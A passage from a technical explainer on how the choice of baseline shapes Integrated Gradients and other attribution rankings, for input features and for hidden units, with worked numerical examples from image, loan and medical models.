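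IG's designers knew that a black reference gives black pixels no credit, and they considered this part of what a reference means. If black stands for absence, a black pixel is an absent feature and deserves no credit. But in an image of a killer whale, the animal's black skin is some of the best evidence for the correct class.

A small model shows what this does to a ranking. It compares killer whale with one rival class, using the average brightness of three regions on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

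$$\text{margin} = -4 \times \text{body} + 2 \times \text{patch} + 0.5 \times \text{water}$$

In the photograph, the whale's body has a brightness of 0, its white patch 0.9 and the water 0.4, so the margin is 2. The model is linear, so each region's attribution is again its weight times the difference between its brightness and the reference brightness. The table sorts the regions by signed attribution. The sections below explain how to construct each reference.

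| Reference | Body, patch, water | Margin there | Body | Patch | Water | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | patch, water, body |
| White | 1, 1, 1 | −1.5 | 4 | −0.2 | −0.3 | body, patch, water |
| Mid-grey | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.75 | 2 | 0.8 | −0.05 | body, patch, water |
| Maximum distance | 1, 0, 1 | −3.5 | 4 | 1.8 | −0.3 | body, patch, water |
| Blurred copy | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | patch, body, water |
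| Nearest tie | 0.40, 0.70, 0.35 | 0 | 1.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 | body, patch, water |

The body has the largest weight, and brightening it to mid-grey would eliminate the whole margin, but the black reference still ranks it last, behind the water. The white reference similarly lowers the white patch's attribution, from 1.8 to −0.2. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) points out that a feature relevant with one baseline can become irrelevant with another. Simple references are still common, according to *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021).

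### Zero, the mean and the opposite image

With a reference of zero, attributions measure what an input adds to an empty one. This suits features for which zero means absence, such as word counts in a document. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) extends the idea from dark images to particle physics, where a classifier may receive a jet (a spray of particles from a collision) as an image, and an empty image contains no jet.

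Zero is a poor baseline when it is a meaningful value of the feature. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a health model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, so zero does not represent a missing measurement well. If a patient's record did contain a zero, IG would give blood sugar no attribution, even though it would be the main reason for the high predicted risk.

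The meaning of a zero baseline also depends on how the analyst prepared the data. If the pipeline rescales every column to a mean of 0, a reference of zeros is the average record. If it rescales pixels to run from −1 to 1, a reference of zeros is a grey image, not a black one. Two analysts who both report a zero baseline may therefore have used different references.

With the mean input as the reference, attributions show what sets an input apart from the average. Features at their average values get no credit, and the average may not resemble any real case. If a column records which of three cities an applicant lives in, for example, its mean is a fraction of each city. Sarpong and Commey note that the ImageNet mean is a uniform grey image, so grey pixels get no credit. They still consider a mean or blurred image more appropriate than zero for image models. *Guidelines for the Choice of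 the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison by Arras and colleagues in which a mean image or mean colour values gave better results than zero.

The maximum-distance reference avoids colour blindness by setting every pixel to whichever end of the brightness range is farther away, so a dark pixel becomes white and a light one black. Every pixel then differs from its reference by at least half the range. But the result is close to a negative of the photograph and contains a lot of information about the original, so it's hard to say what question the comparison answers. In the whale example, the model strongly favours the rival class at this reference, so the attributions add up to 5.5, although the whale's margin in the original photograph is only 2.

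### Blurred and noisy copies

A blurred reference replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Sturmfels and colleagues took the idea from Fong and Vedaldi, who used blurring to represent missing information in images. Attributions computed with this reference measure what the fine detail adds to the coarse layout, which is sensible for a classifier that has to tell similar birds apart by their markings.

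Blurring hardly changes a pixel that is similar to its neighbours, so large smooth areas lose attribution, even if the model relies on them, and edges and texture gain it. In the whale example, the water is far enough from the whale to keep its brightness of 0.4, so its attribution is exactly zero. The analyst must also choose the width of the blur. A narrow blur leaves the reference close to the input, and the model may make the same prediction for both.

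Another way to represent missing information is uniform noise, which gives every pixel a random value from the brightness range. A single noise image can match some of the input's pixels by chance, and those pixels then get no attribution, so part of the ranking depends on the random seed. Averaging the attributions over many noise images removes most of that dependence. For a linear model such as the one above, the averaged attributions converge to the values in the mid-grey row.

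A Gaussian reference is the input plus random noise. The noise averages to zero, apart from the effect of clipping values beyond black or white, so in a linear model the expected attribution of every feature is also zero. Averaging over a few hundred noisy copies leaves a small random remainder whose typical size is proportional to the size of the feature's weight. Ranking features by absolute attribution therefore roughly orders them by the size of their weights and hardly reflects the input.

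In a non-linear model, the attributions from a Gaussian reference add up to the output at the input minus the average output at the noisy copies. They measure how much noise damages the prediction, which is a legitimate thing to ask about, but few people mean this when they ask why a model made a prediction.

### Averaging over the data

Expected Gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, uses real inputs as references and averages over them. With $D$ for the reference distribution, the attribution is

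$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

In practice, $D$ is usually the training set. The method repeatedly draws a training input $x'$ and a random position $\alpha$ on the line from $x'$ to $x$, computes the gradient there, and multiplies each feature's gradient by the difference between its values in $x$ and $x'$. The average of these products is the feature's attribution. The attributions sum to the output at $x$ minus the average output over the training set, so they show which features set $x$ apart from the rest of the data.

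Expected Gradients uses training images as references. Their colours vary at every position, so no single colour loses all its credit. A feature in the middle of its usual range can still get very little credit, because its differences from higher and lower values cancel. Expected Gradients also needs more computation than IG with one reference, because it has to average over references as well as over positions on the line between reference and input. When Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 samples for both methods, Expected Gradients therefore came less close to completeness.

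Sturmfels and colleagues compared these references on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with average or blurred values and measured how fast the logit of the true class fell. Averages over training images and uniform noise did better than most other references. The blurred reference did equally well when the test blurred the pixels, which suggests that such tests favour references that represent absence the same way the test does. When the researchers replaced a box around the centre of each map, all the references performed about equally, and only slightly better than random maps. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best reference.

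### References where the model is undecided

The references so far are chosen from the input side. A reference can also be chosen from the model's output, by looking for an input to which the model assigns every class the same probability. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) proposes such an uninformative reference. Entropy measures the uncertainty of a probability distribution and is highest when all classes are equally probable. At this reference, all logits are equal and all centred logits are zero, so the attributions account for the change from no class preference to the model's prediction.

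Morasso and colleagues argue that a neutral baseline lies by definition on the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the model's preference switches from one class to another. Their algorithm, Informed Baseline Search, finds a sample of points on the boundary, then selects the best one for each input by a fixed criterion. They validated the boundary search against two existing tools, but their experiments use only synthetic data.

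With three or more classes, a point on a decision boundary need not give every class the same probability. On the boundary between A and B, those two classes tie, and C can have any lower probability. Such a point is a natural reference for the margin of A over B because the margin there is zero, so the attributions add up to the input's whole margin. For the centred logit, the corresponding reference is a point where all the classes tie.

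Both proposals share a difficulty because a model's prediction is usually neutral for many different inputs. The whale model's prediction is exactly neutral for three references in the table: the black image, the blurred copy and the nearest tie. The attributions add up to 2 in each case, but the regions rank in a different order each time. With the black image, the attributions also still miss the whale's body, so a neutral prediction does not fix that problem.

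Choosing the tie nearest to the input looks like a way out, but in a linear model it throws away most of the information about the input. Let $w_i$ be the weight of feature $i$ and $m$ the margin at the input. The shortest route to the boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight, and the attribution is

$$m\,\frac{w_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

The order depends only on the squared weights, so it's the same for every input. In the whale example, the body would rank first even for a photograph of a white animal. All attributions also have the same sign, so no feature can count as evidence against the prediction.

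Morasso and colleagues also want the sign of an attribution in a classifier for Alzheimer's disease to show whether a larger hippocampus (a brain region important for memory) moves a patient towards the healthy class. IG alone does not show this, because a reference above the feature's value reverses the sign. With the nearest tie as the reference, the whale's body has an attribution of 1.58 because it is darker than the reference and the slope is negative, so brightening the body would lower the margin. To read the direction from a ranking, one also needs to know whether each feature lies above or below its reference.

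*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) constructs the reference image from the input rather than choosing it in advance. It changes the input in small steps that move the model's prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes. The method aims to keep the predictions on the shortest path under a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. It then integrates the gradients along the resulting path of images, with the last image serving as the reference. The method can also move the prediction towards a tie between two chosen classes.

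Although this method defines its target using probabilities, it attributes the raw logit of the class, so the part common to all classes stays in the result. The path can also stop before the probabilities are equal, and the attributions then account only for the distance covered. In tests on six ImageNet networks, the method improved most clearly on Magnitude Aligned Scoring and was competitive on several other measures. It penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, but a smooth image with equal class probabilities may not look like a photograph.

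### A chosen comparison group

Many questions about a decision compare it with a specific alternative. For example, a rejected loan applicant usually wants to know what distinguishes them from people who got a loan, so the reference should be a set of accepted applicants.

Suppose a lender's classifier can accept an application, reject it or refer it to a person. Its margin of rejection over acceptance falls by 0.05 for every thousand pounds of income and rises by 1 for every missed payment. The applicant earns £30,000 and has missed 2 payments.

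| Comparison group | Average income | Average missed payments | Attribution to income | Attribution to missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | £40,000 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Accepted applicants | £44,000 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Income ranks first when the reference is all applicants, because missed payments are common among them, but missed payments rank first by a wide margin when the reference is accepted applicants. A rejection letter that gave low income as the main reason would describe how the applicant differs from the average applicant, which is probably not what the applicant asked.

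In physics, the natural comparison group is often the background, the ordinary events from which a classifier must separate a rare signal. According to Martino and Tschiatschek, the particle-physics work described above found that averages over background events can give more meaningful attributions than a zero reference.

A comparison group can also hide a feature's influence. If the lender compares an applicant only with accepted people from the same postcode, the postcode gets zero attribution, even if the model relies on it heavily. The same happens to any other feature used for matching. Matching helps show which other features matter once the postcode is fixed, but the postcode's zero attribution is not evidence that the model ignores it.

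### Hentschel's neutral reference

In a self-published note in June 2026, Ludger Hentschel proposed a reference that combines a neutral prediction with real data. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) extended it to Shapley values in July. Hentschel asks why the model produced this output rather than its unconditional prediction, which is the prediction one would make without knowing anything about the input.

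For a classifier, the unconditional prediction is the set of class frequencies. If classes A, B and C make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the data, taking the logarithms of these frequencies and subtracting the mean logarithm gives centred logits of 0.48, −0.04 and −0.44. Centring is necessary because the frequencies do not determine the constant shared by all the logits. The analyst then averages the attributions over a reference distribution of real inputs for which the model's centred logits are close to these values. All the centred logits have to match, because two inputs can have the same probability for A but very different probabilities for B and C.

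Hentschel's regression example shows why the mean input is not neutral. The model is $(x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, and his figures are consistent with both features having a mean of 0 and $x_1$ having a variance of 1. Under those assumptions, the model predicts 1 at the mean input, but its average prediction over the data is 2. This is because the squared term averages 2 (the variance of 1 plus $(0 - 1)^2 = 1$) and $x_2$ averages 0.

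For the input (−0.5, 0.8), the model predicts 3.05. The model is a sum of one term per feature, so each feature's IG attribution is the change in its term. The last row of the table assumes independent, normally distributed features with a variance of 1, and it required numerical integration.

| Reference | Prediction there | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input, (0, 0) | 1 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 2.05 | $x_1$, $x_2$ |
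| Single point, (0, 1) | 2 | 1.25 | −0.20 | 1.05 | $x_1$, $x_2$ |
| Single point, (−0.41, 0) | 2 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.05 | $x_2$, $x_1$ |
| All data | 2 on average | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.05 | $x_2$, $x_1$ |
| Data with a prediction of 2 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 1.05 | $x_1$, $x_2$ |

The two single points both have the neutral prediction but rank the features in opposite orders. Decision-boundary references have the same problem. Averaging over all data with a prediction of 2 avoids having to choose between the points, because the data determine how much weight each one gets.

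Averaging over the whole dataset also gives attributions that add up to 1.05, but it reverses Hentschel's order. The predictions for the dataset average 2, but individual predictions range from far below to far above that value. In a regression like this one, the case for Hentschel's reference has to be that each comparison should be with an input whose prediction is unremarkable. The total doesn't favor that reference, because Expected Gradients also accounts for the difference from 2.

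For classifiers, the two averages can also differ in their totals. Suppose three classes are equally common, and the model's centred logits are typically (8, −4, −4) for images of A, (−2, 4, −2) for images of B and (−2, −2, 4) for images of C. The average is about (1.33, −0.67, −0.67), which gives A a probability of 79 per cent. Hentschel's reference starts from zero, whereas Expected Gradients would explain A's centred logit from a starting point that already favours A, although A is no more common than B or C.

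But if a classifier is confident about almost everything, hardly any real inputs produce a near-neutral prediction, and in the example just given there may be none. The analyst then has to accept less neutral inputs or average over very few, and the choice of how far to widen the search can also change the ranking. The inputs that do qualify are often strange, such as a scrawl that could be any of several digits.

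Hentschel's experimental evidence is also limited. In the June note, Hentschel compares four references on a dataset of 1,797 digit images, using a classifier with 98.1 per cent test accuracy. Such an accurate classifier probably gives all ten digits similar probabilities for very few of those images. An experiment this small cannot show how the method performs with large images or hundreds of classes.

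### Inputs the model has never seen

Training does not correct a network's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data, so that behaviour is largely a matter of chance. Black images, noise and maximum-distance images are all unlike ordinary photographs, so an attribution that starts from them partly reflects this behaviour. The problem may be worst near the reference. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the output for the correct class rose quickly at the start of the path and then flattened, so most of the attribution came from images close to the reference.

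Using real images as references reduces the problem but does not solve it. Expected Gradients starts from a real photograph, but halfway between that photograph and the input, the model receives a blend of the two, which looks like a double exposure.

When features are correlated, a model's untested behaviour can change the ranking. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal for every record in the data. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $3x_1 - 2x_2$ then make identical predictions on all the data, so no test on real records could tell them apart. But for the input (1, 1) and a reference of (0, 0), IG gives the two features attributions of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) respectively, so the rankings differ. A realistic path does not help. Every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) also has equal features, but the gradient at each point measures what would happen if one feature changed without the other.

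The same issue arises in the dispute over interventional and conditional Shapley values. The interventional version replaces an absent feature with values from the reference data, regardless of the features that remain. The conditional version uses values that are plausible given those features. In the example above, knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so conditional Shapley values give each feature half the credit in all three models.

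The choice between interventional and conditional attributions can change which feature ranks first. Suppose the model is $x_1 + 0.7x_3$, where $x_3$ is independent of the other two features, and all three features equal 1 and have mean 0. The interventional attributions to $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1, 0 and 0.7, while the conditional ones are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. The top feature changes from $x_1$ to $x_3$, and $x_2$, which the model does not use, ties with $x_1$.

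Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version in risk management because the interventional one evaluates the model on combinations of values that never occur. The interventional version is better for finding out which columns a model uses, because it gives zero attribution to columns the model ignores. IG and Expected Gradients also give these columns zero attribution. The conditional version is more useful for finding columns that carry the same information as the ones the model uses, for example when looking for proxies for a protected characteristic.

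### Is there one right reference?

A single neutral reference is appealing because it would leave the analyst nothing to choose, but its supporters define neutral in different ways. The maximum-entropy proposal requires equal predicted probabilities for all classes, Morasso and colleagues require a point on the decision boundary, and Hentschel requires predicted probabilities that match the class frequencies.

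These definitions can differ widely when some classes are rare. Suppose a screening model classifies patients, of whom 90 per cent are healthy, 8 per cent mildly ill and 2 per cent seriously ill. The margin of seriously ill over healthy is 0 at equal probabilities and about −3.8 at the class frequencies. A patient with a one-in-three chance of serious illness is already alarming, so attributions from equal probabilities leave out whatever evidence raised the risk from 2 per cent to that level. Hentschel's starting point suits a doctor's question better here. Equal probabilities make more sense when the class frequencies are an accident of how someone collected the data.

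Others hope to remove the arbitrariness by averaging over many baselines. Martino and Tschiatschek credit Expected Gradients with reducing dependence on any particular baseline and making attributions more stable. Averaging does reduce dependence on a single image, but the result still depends on which inputs are averaged. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether choosing a distribution only postpones the problem. The loan example suggests that it does, because both comparison groups consist of real applicants but produce different attributions.

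Sarpong and Commey consider this dependence a fault only if researchers fail to state the baseline or present a setting-dependent result as canonical. Their example is the model $x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where two references give different results, each correct for a different question. A reference of (0, 0) gives each feature one half, while a reference of (1, 0) gives all the attribution to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ changes.

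This position is the most convincing of the three, and Hentschel is closer to it than his title suggests. He also argues that the question should determine the reference, and he calls his choice canonical only for the question of why the output differs from the unconditional prediction. But stating the reference is not enough if the analyst chose it after seeing the rankings. A lender could try twenty comparison groups, pick the one that puts an embarrassing feature near the bottom, and accurately report which group it used. The analyst has to choose the question before seeing the rankings, and it has to be one that the person affected by the decision would recognise.

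### Making the choice

The analyst should first write down the question in the form "Why this output rather than that one?" because the second half usually determines the type of reference. If the comparison is with acceptance, the reference should be accepted applicants. If it is with the usual result, the reference should be an average over the data or, if enough suitable inputs exist, Hentschel's neutral set. If it is with the same scene without detail, the reference should be a blurred copy. Zero is a good choice only if someone can explain what an input of zeros would represent in the real world.

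The next step is to run the model on the reference, which takes seconds and catches many mistakes. If the question is why an applicant was rejected rather than accepted, the model should accept the reference applicants. It may not if past human decisions defined the group. If the reference is supposed to be neutral, the predicted probabilities should be close to equal or to the class frequencies, depending on which sense of neutral the analyst chose. For a set of references, the analyst should check the individual predictions as well as their average, since confident predictions for different classes can average to a result that looks undecided.

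The last check is whether the reference is realistic. Records can be checked for impossible values or combinations, such as a blood sugar of zero or a ten-year-old with a mortgage. For images, it helps to view the reference and a few blends between it and the input, and to plot the model's output along the path from one to the other. If most of the change in output happens among images that resemble nothing in the training data, the ranking depends on untested behaviour. A reference closer to real inputs is then preferable, provided it still suits the question being asked.

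Finally, the analyst should list the features whose values are equal or nearly equal in the input and the reference. These features will rank low however the model uses them. If one of them matters to the question, as the black skin does for the whale, the reference is wrong for that question. If several references pass all these checks, the analyst should compute the ranking from each of them, because the question gives no reason to prefer one ranking over another.

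## Ranking hidden units instead of input features

An analyst may want to know which neurons or channels inside a network contributed most to a prediction. This still requires choosing an output and a reference, but the reference is harder to choose than it is for input features. An input feature represents something outside the model, such as brightness or income, so people can argue about what its absence would look like. A hidden unit's activation of 3 has no such meaning, and training could have produced the same classifier with an activation of 30 instead. Units before the last layer also affect the output only through later layers, so the method for computing their contributions involves further choices.

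### From the last layer to earlier ones

In the last hidden layer, a unit's contribution to a logit is exactly its weight times the difference between its activation and the reference, as in the three-unit example.

Later layers combine the activation of a deeper unit with those of other units in non-linear ways. Conductance, a method by Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, extends IG to such units. With $h_j$ for the activation of unit $j$, it is

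$$\mathrm{Cond}_j(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where both derivatives refer to the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ on the line from the reference to the input. The first derivative gives the effect of the unit on the output. The second, multiplied by $x_i - x'_i$ and added up over the features, gives the speed at which the unit's activation changes along the line. Conductance therefore adds up the effects of all the small changes in the unit between the reference and the input. The conductances of all units in a layer sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, provided no connection skips the layer. In the last hidden layer the first derivative is a constant weight $w_j$, and the formula reduces to $w_j\,(h_j(x) - h_j(x'))$, the exact product again.

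Internal influence, by Leino and colleagues, averages only the derivative of the output with respect to the unit over a chosen set of inputs, such as those on IG's line. It does not account for how much the unit's activation changed. In the three-unit layer, it ranks the units 1, 2, 3 by their weights to A, even for an input on which unit 1 is off. Like the slopes in the investment example, this ranking shows where a small change would have the most effect.

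Neuron Shapley, by Ghorbani and Zou, removes units in many different orders and scores each unit by the average change its removal causes in a measure of performance, such as accuracy over a dataset. Averaging over orders matters when units duplicate each other. Suppose the output is the larger of two activations, and both are 1. Setting only one of them to zero leaves the output at 1, so removing each unit on its own gives both a score of 0. Their Shapley values are one half each, because the output drops from 1 to 0 when the second unit is removed, and each unit is second in half of the orders.

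A channel in a convolutional layer has a separate activation at every position in the image, so ranking channels also requires a rule for combining positions. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* illustrates the problem with two lists of scores, (1, −1) and (0.4, 0.4). Its example combines channels at one position, but the arithmetic is the same for positions in one channel. Summing the signed scores gives 0 and 0.8, which ranks the second list first. Summing the absolute values gives 2 and 0.8, and summing only the positive scores gives 1 and 0.8, so both of these rules rank the first list first.

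### A reference input or a reference activation

Conductance uses a reference input to determine the baseline activations of the hidden units. An analyst can also set those activations directly and run only the later layers, which can give a very different baseline. A black image does not switch off every unit, because biases keep some of them active, so a "zero baseline" in a ranking of units could mean either a black image or a layer of zeros. There may also be no input that produces a layer of zeros. For example, if one unit responds to bright images and another to dark ones, and every image activates at least one of them, no image sets both to zero.

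The results can differ even when both procedures start and end with the same activations. Suppose one unit computes $x^2$, another computes $x$, and the output is their product. The input is 1 and the reference is 0, so the activations go from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the output rises from 0 to 1. Conductance follows the activations that real inputs produce, and its value for the first unit is

$$\int_0^1 x \cdot 2x\,dx = \frac{2}{3}$$

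The second unit gets the remaining third. IG applied directly to the activations follows a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), on which the two activations are always equal, and gives each unit one half.

A reference input is useful for comparing two inputs, because all units change together as they would in normal use. It is easier to study what one unit does by setting its activation directly, because the other units in its layer keep their values. However, this can create combinations of activations that the later layers never received in training.

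### Zero, the mean, another input or an optimised constant

An analyst who sets activations directly can use four common references. The simplest is zero, which is a problem for units that are always active. Suppose one unit in the last hidden layer has an activation between 9.8 and 10.2 on every input, while another unit's activation varies widely. Suppose also that each unit's weights average zero over the classes, so centring makes no difference.

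| | Activation | Mean activation | Weight to A | Contribution from zero | Contribution from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady unit | 10.1 | 10 | 1 | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| Variable unit | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

With zero as the reference, the steady unit ranks first, although it adds about 10 to A's logit whatever the input is. The unit acts like a bias, and biases get no attribution. An engineer could move most of its contribution into the class biases by lowering the unit's own bias by 9.8 and raising each class's bias by 9.8 times the unit's weight to that class. Every logit in the dataset would stay the same, but the unit's activation on this input and its contribution from zero would both drop to 0.3. The unit's mean activation would also fall by 9.8, so its contribution from the mean would stay at 0.1. Zero is still the right reference for someone who plans to delete the unit, because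 deletion removes the constant level too.

The mean is a less suitable baseline for a unit that is usually off. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest, and the next unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h - 0.5)$. The mean activation is 1, which makes the next unit output 0.5, and neither value occurs on any input. The table gives the first unit's attributions for the next unit's output.

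| Reference for the first unit | Value | Next unit's output there | Attribution when the unit is on | Attribution when it is off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.5 | 9 | −0.5 |
| Another input | 0 or 10 | 0 or 9.5 | 9.5 or 0 | 0 or −9.5 |
| Optimised constant | 1.45 | 0.95 | 8.55 | −0.95 |

Activation patching replaces a unit's activation with its value on another input, so the replacement is always realistic. The result depends heavily on which input the analyst picks, so patching works best when there is a specific case to compare with. Averaged over the whole dataset, patching gives 8.55 and −0.95 in this example.

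The last row follows optimal ablation, Li and Janson's method of fixing the unit at the constant that minimises the model's loss over a dataset. This is meant to measure the effect of losing the unit's information, without the added effect of feeding strange values to later layers. The table uses squared error in the next unit's output as the loss, so the best constant makes that output equal to its average of 0.95. With absolute error, any constant up to 0.5 would be equally good. An analyst who uses this reference therefore has to state the loss and the dataset, and run an optimisation for each unit.

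Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a short post in favour of using IG between hidden layers, raises a problem with the mean that also appears in the same example. The next unit's average output is 0.95, but its output is 0.5 when the first unit is at its average. Attributions that start from the mean of one layer therefore do not add up to the next layer's distance from its own mean. Zero can have the same problem, because a sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 when its input is zero. Apollo Research had no principled way to pick the baseline. For explaining one prediction, the mean is usually a better default than zero, because it leaves out activation levels that are the same for every input. Units that are mostly off are also worth ranking by patching from a few relevant inputs.

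### Centring on VGG16 and ResNet50

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* includes a direct test of centring inside a network. For each class, the method scores every position in the network's final feature map with a Grad-CAM-style weighted sum of the activations of all channels at that position. It then traces which pixels produced the activations at each position, weights each resulting pixel map by the position's score, and adds the maps together.

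The researchers compared raw scores, scores centred over the classes, and centred scores with negative values set to zero (clipped). They used 752 ImageNet photographs with outlines of the objects.

| Network | Scores | Top pixel on the object | Attribution on the object | Sparseness | Fidelity | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Raw | 0.906 | 0.490 | 0.746 | 0.068 | 0.107 |
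| VGG16 | Centred | 0.920 | 0.404 | 0.748 | 0.071 | 0.104 |
| VGG16 | Centred, clipped | 0.925 | 0.561 | 0.788 | 0.069 | 0.099 |
| ResNet50 | Raw | 0.918 | 0.507 | 0.596 | 0.075 | 0.115 |
| ResNet50 | Centred | 0.958 | 0.439 | 0.629 | 0.078 | 0.100 |
| ResNet50 | Centred, clipped | 0.953 | 0.576 | 0.724 | 0.082 | 0.104 |

Centring alone reduced the share of attribution on the object, from 0.490 to 0.404 on VGG16 and from 0.507 to 0.439 on ResNet50. It improved the other four measures, some only slightly. Clipping then raised the share on the object well above its raw level on both networks. However, fidelity fell slightly on VGG16, and on ResNet50 the top pixel landed on the object a little less often and the maps became slightly less stable.

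The researchers attribute the damage from centring to regions of counter-evidence, such as the cat in a map for "dog". This cannot be the whole explanation, because their measure counts only positive attribution. The pixel maps probably also contain some negative values. When a position outside the object has a negative centred score, multiplying that score by a negative value from the pixel map gives positive attribution there. Clipping removes those positions before the multiplication.

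The comparison lacks a fourth version, raw scores with negatives set to zero, so it cannot separate the benefit of centring from that of clipping. Fidelity, the correlation between the attributions of 200 randomly chosen pixels and the fall in the logit when those pixels are set to zero, stays below 0.09 in every row, which is too weak to decide between the versions. The test supports centring followed by clipping for maps meant to show where an object is. For a ranking of units, however, clipping discards evidence against the class, which an analyst may need.

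### Units that respond to what is missing

Some hidden units matter because they are inactive. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines an encoded absence as a concept whose presence lowers a neuron's activation. Such a neuron can have a negative weight on a unit that detects the concept, and a source of positive input that keeps it active when the concept is absent. In the paper's example, a classifier recognises an Irish setter partly by the absence of a Sussex spaniel's snout.

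Standard attributions on a photograph of a setter usually miss this evidence because the photograph contains no spaniel snout. Hesse and colleagues therefore also compute attributions for the setter class on images of other classes, where a spaniel's snout gets a negative attribution for "setter". They tested this on a small hand-built network in which one output adds rightward motion and subtracts leftward motion. Attributions on an example with motion in both directions revealed the subtraction, which standard attributions had missed. The researchers warn that attributions can be noisy, so a negative one does not prove an encoded absence. Methods that rank by absolute value hide the effect because they discard the sign.

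The choice of reference determines whether a unit with zero activation can receive any attribution. Suppose the setter logit is 2 times the activation of a setter-snout unit minus 3 times the activation of a spaniel-snout unit. On a photograph of a setter, the setter-snout unit has an activation of 1 and the spaniel-snout unit has an activation of 0.

| Reference | Activations there (setter, spaniel) | Contribution of setter unit | Contribution of spaniel unit |
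|---|---|---|---|
| Both units off | 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average over equal numbers of both breeds | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A spaniel photograph | 0, 1 | 2 | 3 |

The spaniel unit gets no credit and ranks last when both units are off in the reference, but it ranks first with either of the other references. A reference with all units off cannot show that a unit's absence from the input mattered, because that unit is off in both the input and the reference. In a linear layer like this one, using a spaniel photograph as the reference gives the same information as computing attributions for "setter" on the spaniel photograph, although the spaniel unit gets 3 in the first case and −3 in the second.

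The problem also affects input references. With a black reference image, black evidence such as the killer whale's skin receives no attribution, and even with an ideal empty image, a missing snout would receive none. To find evidence that depends on a concept's absence, the analyst needs references that contain the concept, such as images of the most plausible rival class.

### Ranking concepts by margin

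Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers instead rank directions in activation space, which they call concepts. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, rank concepts by their effect on the margin between two classes. For each target class, they approximate the activations in the penultimate layer of a ResNet50 as non-negative combinations of ten concepts. They apply IG to the margin, starting from a reference where every concept's coefficient is zero.

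Only a linear layer follows the penultimate activations, so the integral has a simple result. If the activations contain an amount $u_i$ of concept $i$, whose direction is $v_i$, and the weight vectors of classes $a$ and $b$ are $w_a$ and $w_b$, the concept's attribution is

$$u_i\,(w_a - w_b)\cdot v_i$$

This score is an amount times a difference in weights, as in the margin rows of the three-unit example. A positive score supports $a$ over $b$, and a negative score does the opposite. The score also splits into the concept's effect on the logit of $a$ and its effect on the logit of $b$.

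The split is useful for classes that look alike. The model often confuses beagles with English foxhounds, and several concepts raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled in the margin. One concept that mattered a lot for "beagle" in general mattered much less for telling the two breeds apart. Another favoured the foxhound, although it was extracted from the beagle class. More of these concepts clearly supported "beagle" when the comparison was with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the model confuses with the beagle less often.

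Visser and colleagues checked the rankings on 202 pairs of classes by removing two concepts and measuring the change in the margin. Concepts picked by their ranking had a larger effect than random choices, and concepts ranked for supporting the rival class also had a clearly larger effect than those from a standard ranking for the target class. But unlike theirs, the standard ranking explains one class instead of a margin and uses a variance-based method whose scores are never negative. Applying IG to the target logit alone would have isolated the effect of using the margin. Visser and colleagues advise caution about the size of the scores, because ten concepts only approximate the activations.

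With a zero reference, a concept missing from the input gets no credit, so this ranking cannot show that the lack of a foxhound feature supported "beagle". Concepts extracted only from beagle images may not even include that feature. To find encoded absences, an analyst would need a different reference and a set of concepts from both classes, which the definition allows.

### Which rankings survive a change of units

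Networks with different hidden units can implement the same classifier, so a ranking that depends on which version training happened to produce is hard to defend. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 5 and dividing its outgoing weights by 5 leaves every output unchanged. In the three-unit example, doing this to unit 2 raises its activation from 1 to 5 and lowers its weight to A from 2 to 0.4. The unit moves from last place to first when ranked by activation, and from second place to last when ranked by weight. Its contribution relative to a zero baseline is still 2, so its rank by contribution does not change.

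Shifting a unit and correcting the biases, as with the steady unit above, can also leave every logit unchanged. A third change mixes the units of a layer, for example by rotating the axes of the activation space, and adjusts the weights that follow. The table shows which rankings stay the same if the analyst recomputes the mean after each change.

| Ranking by | Rescaled unit | Shifted unit | Rotated layer |
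|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | changes | changes | changes |
| Weight, or internal influence | changes | same | changes |
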